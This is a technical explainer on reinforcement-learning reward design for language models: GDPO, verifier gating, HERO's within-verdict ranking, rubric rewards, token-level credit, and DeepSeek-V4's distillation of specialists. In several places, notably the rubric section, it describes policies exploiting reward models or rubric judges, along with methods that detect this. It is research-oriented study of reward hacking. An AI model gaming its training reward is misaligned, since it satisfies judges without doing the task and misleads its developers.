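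GDPO still ranks C, a wrong answer, first in the running example. The normalised verifier rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the normalised reward model scores are −0.56, −0.87, +1.69 and −0.26. Their sums, before the batch normalisation, are +0.44, +0.13, +0.69 and −1.26. The right answers now have positive advantages, however, and a verifier weight of 1.3 is enough to put both above C. Normalisation also limits how far apart two scores can be, so in a group of four, a verifier weight above $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ keeps every passing answer ahead of every failing one, whatever the reward model's scores.

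The experiments used only rule-based rewards, so they do not test GDPO with a learned reward model. On a tool-calling task, averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. When the only change to GRPO was removing the division by the standard deviation, no outputs were correctly formatted. *APE* (2026) applies GDPO to image prompts with a vision-language model as the judge, which is closer to using a learned reward model.

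### The verifier as a gate

A gate counts the second reward only if the answer passes the verifier:

$$R = R_{\text{verifier}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{verifier}} = 1]\, R_{\text{model}}.$$

In the example, the rewards become 1.2, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.26, +0.70, −0.98 and −0.98. C's high score no longer affects its reward. But if the reward model scored B at −1.5, B's gated reward would be −0.5, and the wrong answers would rank above it. The developer therefore has to rescale the scores so that a low one cannot cancel the reward for passing. Gating also cannot distinguish between answers when they all fail, because they all receive 0.

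Liu and colleagues tested a gate on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One reward was for a right answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Without the gate, the policy quickly learned to write short answers and lost accuracy. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed this. With the gate, only right answers could earn the length reward. The results on AIME 2024 were:

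| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both methods but also led to more long answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but gated GDPO was also at least slightly more accurate than gated GRPO on the other four benchmarks.

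*VeriGate* (2026) uses the verifier to decide when to train on a process reward model's scores. If a group contains both passes and failures, training uses the ordinary GRPO advantage. If every answer fails, training computes each step's advantage from the normalised step scores instead. The scores therefore can't override a pass, but a policy can still exploit them on problems it never solves.

### Ranking within the passing and failing answers

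HERO, the method of Tao and colleagues, lets the reward model rank answers only against others with the same verdict. It rescales the scores $s$ separately among the passing and the failing answers to a prompt:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta\, \dfrac{s - \min s}{\max s - \min s} & \text{if the answer passes,} \\[8pt] -\alpha + 2\alpha\, \dfrac{s - \min s}{\max s - \min s} & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

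The minimum and maximum are taken over the answers with the same verdict. For easily checked problems, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, so passing answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and failing ones between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Answer | Gated reward | Advantage | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | +1.26 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| B | 0.9 | +0.70 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| C | 0 | −0.98 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
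| D | 0 | −0.98 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

C's inflated score now reduces its penalty only slightly. The rescaling removes information about the size of the differences. A scores 0.3 points higher than B, and C scores 1.9 points higher than D, but both gaps become 0.1.

The protection disappears when every answer gets the same verdict. Suppose all four answers had failed but kept their reward-model scores. Their HERO rewards would differ by at most 0.1, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn them into advantages of −0.56, −0.87, +1.69 and −0.26. The reward model alone would determine the update, and a smaller $\alpha$ would not weaken it. This gives the policy something to learn from on hard prompts, but wrong reward-model scores can also do the most damage here.

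Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on four easily checked benchmarks and, after the slash, on two harder to check, where GPT-4o compared the answers with reference solutions:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
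| Half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO leads in every row and also has the highest averages with a second base model. The size of its lead over the reward model is less certain because the reward-model results for the last two training sets are identical on all four easily checked benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking wrong answers. Ranking only those, and giving every right answer a reward of 1, raised accuracy on the easily checked benchmarks from 59.4% to 61.4%. Using a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead added only 0.8 points to HERO's 62.0%.

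HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Without this weight, accuracy was 60.8%. As the formula is written, GRPO would cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the weight can have an effect only if the code applies it after that division or omits the division.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* splits one overall judgement into a list of items that a judge, usually a language model, can check separately. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, at the cost of depending heavily on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) gives a formula for the reward:

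$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k - \sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k (1 - b_k)}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies that item. The term $b_k$ is 0 for a merit and 1 for a fault to avoid, so avoiding a fault adds nothing and committing it subtracts $w_k$.

A rubric for 17 × 24 might give 2 points for the final number 408, 1 for correct partial products and 1 for a clear layout, and subtract 1 for a false calculation. The total is divided by 4, the maximum. If all four answers are clearly laid out, A and B earn 4/4 = 1, C earns (1 − 1)/4 = 0 and D earns (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. D now ranks above C because its partial products are right.

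A program can check some rubric items, such as the final number, but others, such as layout, need a judge model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates the two kinds and trains the judge before using it. For checkable items, the judge is rewarded for extracting the right value from an answer, and for the rest, it is rewarded for matching the median verdict of several stronger models.

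Rubrics can help even where a verifier exists. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge with a rubric of typical errors produced better policies in both maths and coding than the same kind of judge without one. In maths, it also produced better policies than a verifier did.

A policy can still exploit a rubric, because it learns to satisfy the judge rather than to meet the purpose of each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks this by having a stronger panel of judges grade the same answers and counting the items that the training judge accepts but the panel rejects. *MetaRubric* takes an answer, removes the evidence that an item requires, and checks whether the judge still gives credit for that item.

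### Credit for the part that an item concerns

Adding up the items discards the information about which one failed. Several 2026 methods use it to divide credit within an answer:

- *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a network to score how relevant each token is to each item. Two answers that satisfy the same share of items can then get different token-level updates.
- *CoCA* (2026) gives each item a positive or negative budget and spreads it over the relevant tokens, keeping the average over the whole answer equal to the budget. Suppose that C has three equally long steps and a budget of −0.75 for its wrong partial product. If the whole budget goes to that step, its tokens get −2.25 and the others get nothing.
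- *DRACO* (2026) has the judge cite the steps behind each verdict and divides the answer's advantage among the steps by weight. With an advantage of −1 and weights of 1, 3 and 1, C's steps get −0.6, −1.8 and −0.6. No step's credit can have the opposite sign to the answer's, so C's correct first step still gets some blame.
- *Using Experience Twice* (2026) compares the policy's probability for each token with and without the rubric in its prompt, and adds a multiple of the change in log-probability to the advantage. If the rubric lowers the probability of C's false product from 0.4 to 0.1, the change is −1.39. With a multiplier of 0.5, the token's advantage falls from −1 to −1.69.

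*Rubrics to Tokens* reports higher instruction-following accuracy than all its baselines. But each of these methods relies on a model's judgement of which tokens matter, so it predicts their effect rather than measuring it by resampling. Some rubric items also don't concern any particular part of the answer. A polite tone depends on the whole text, and if an answer omits a necessary warning, no token contains the mistake.

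### From mixed rewards to merged specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines verifiers and reward models differently from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models with GRPO, using rules and tests to score tasks that were easy to verify. For the rest, it replaced conventional reward models with a *generative reward model*, which reasons in text before giving a score and uses rubrics to judge answers. The policy itself served as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trained it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says this design gives robust scores with few human annotations, but its description of the method doesn't compare the policy's judging with that of an independent judge, which would be less likely to miss the same errors as the policy.

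DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists by *on-policy distillation*, which replaced the earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards. The final model $\pi_\theta$ writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

This also changes the credit assignment, because the merging stage has a target at every position instead of a single score to divide among the tokens. A common version of the method gives each sampled token the advantage $\log(\pi_{E_i}/\pi_\theta)$, which is positive if the specialist makes the token more probable than the final model does. DeepSeek instead compared the two models' probabilities for all possible tokens, because the estimate from sampled tokens was noisy and often made training unstable. The specialists themselves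 had been trained with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit.

The description does not explain how verdicts on rubric items become a reward or give values for the weights $w_i$. Other developers may mix their rewards differently. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites reports by Xiaomi and DeepSeek as a sign that rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks are used in practice at large scale.
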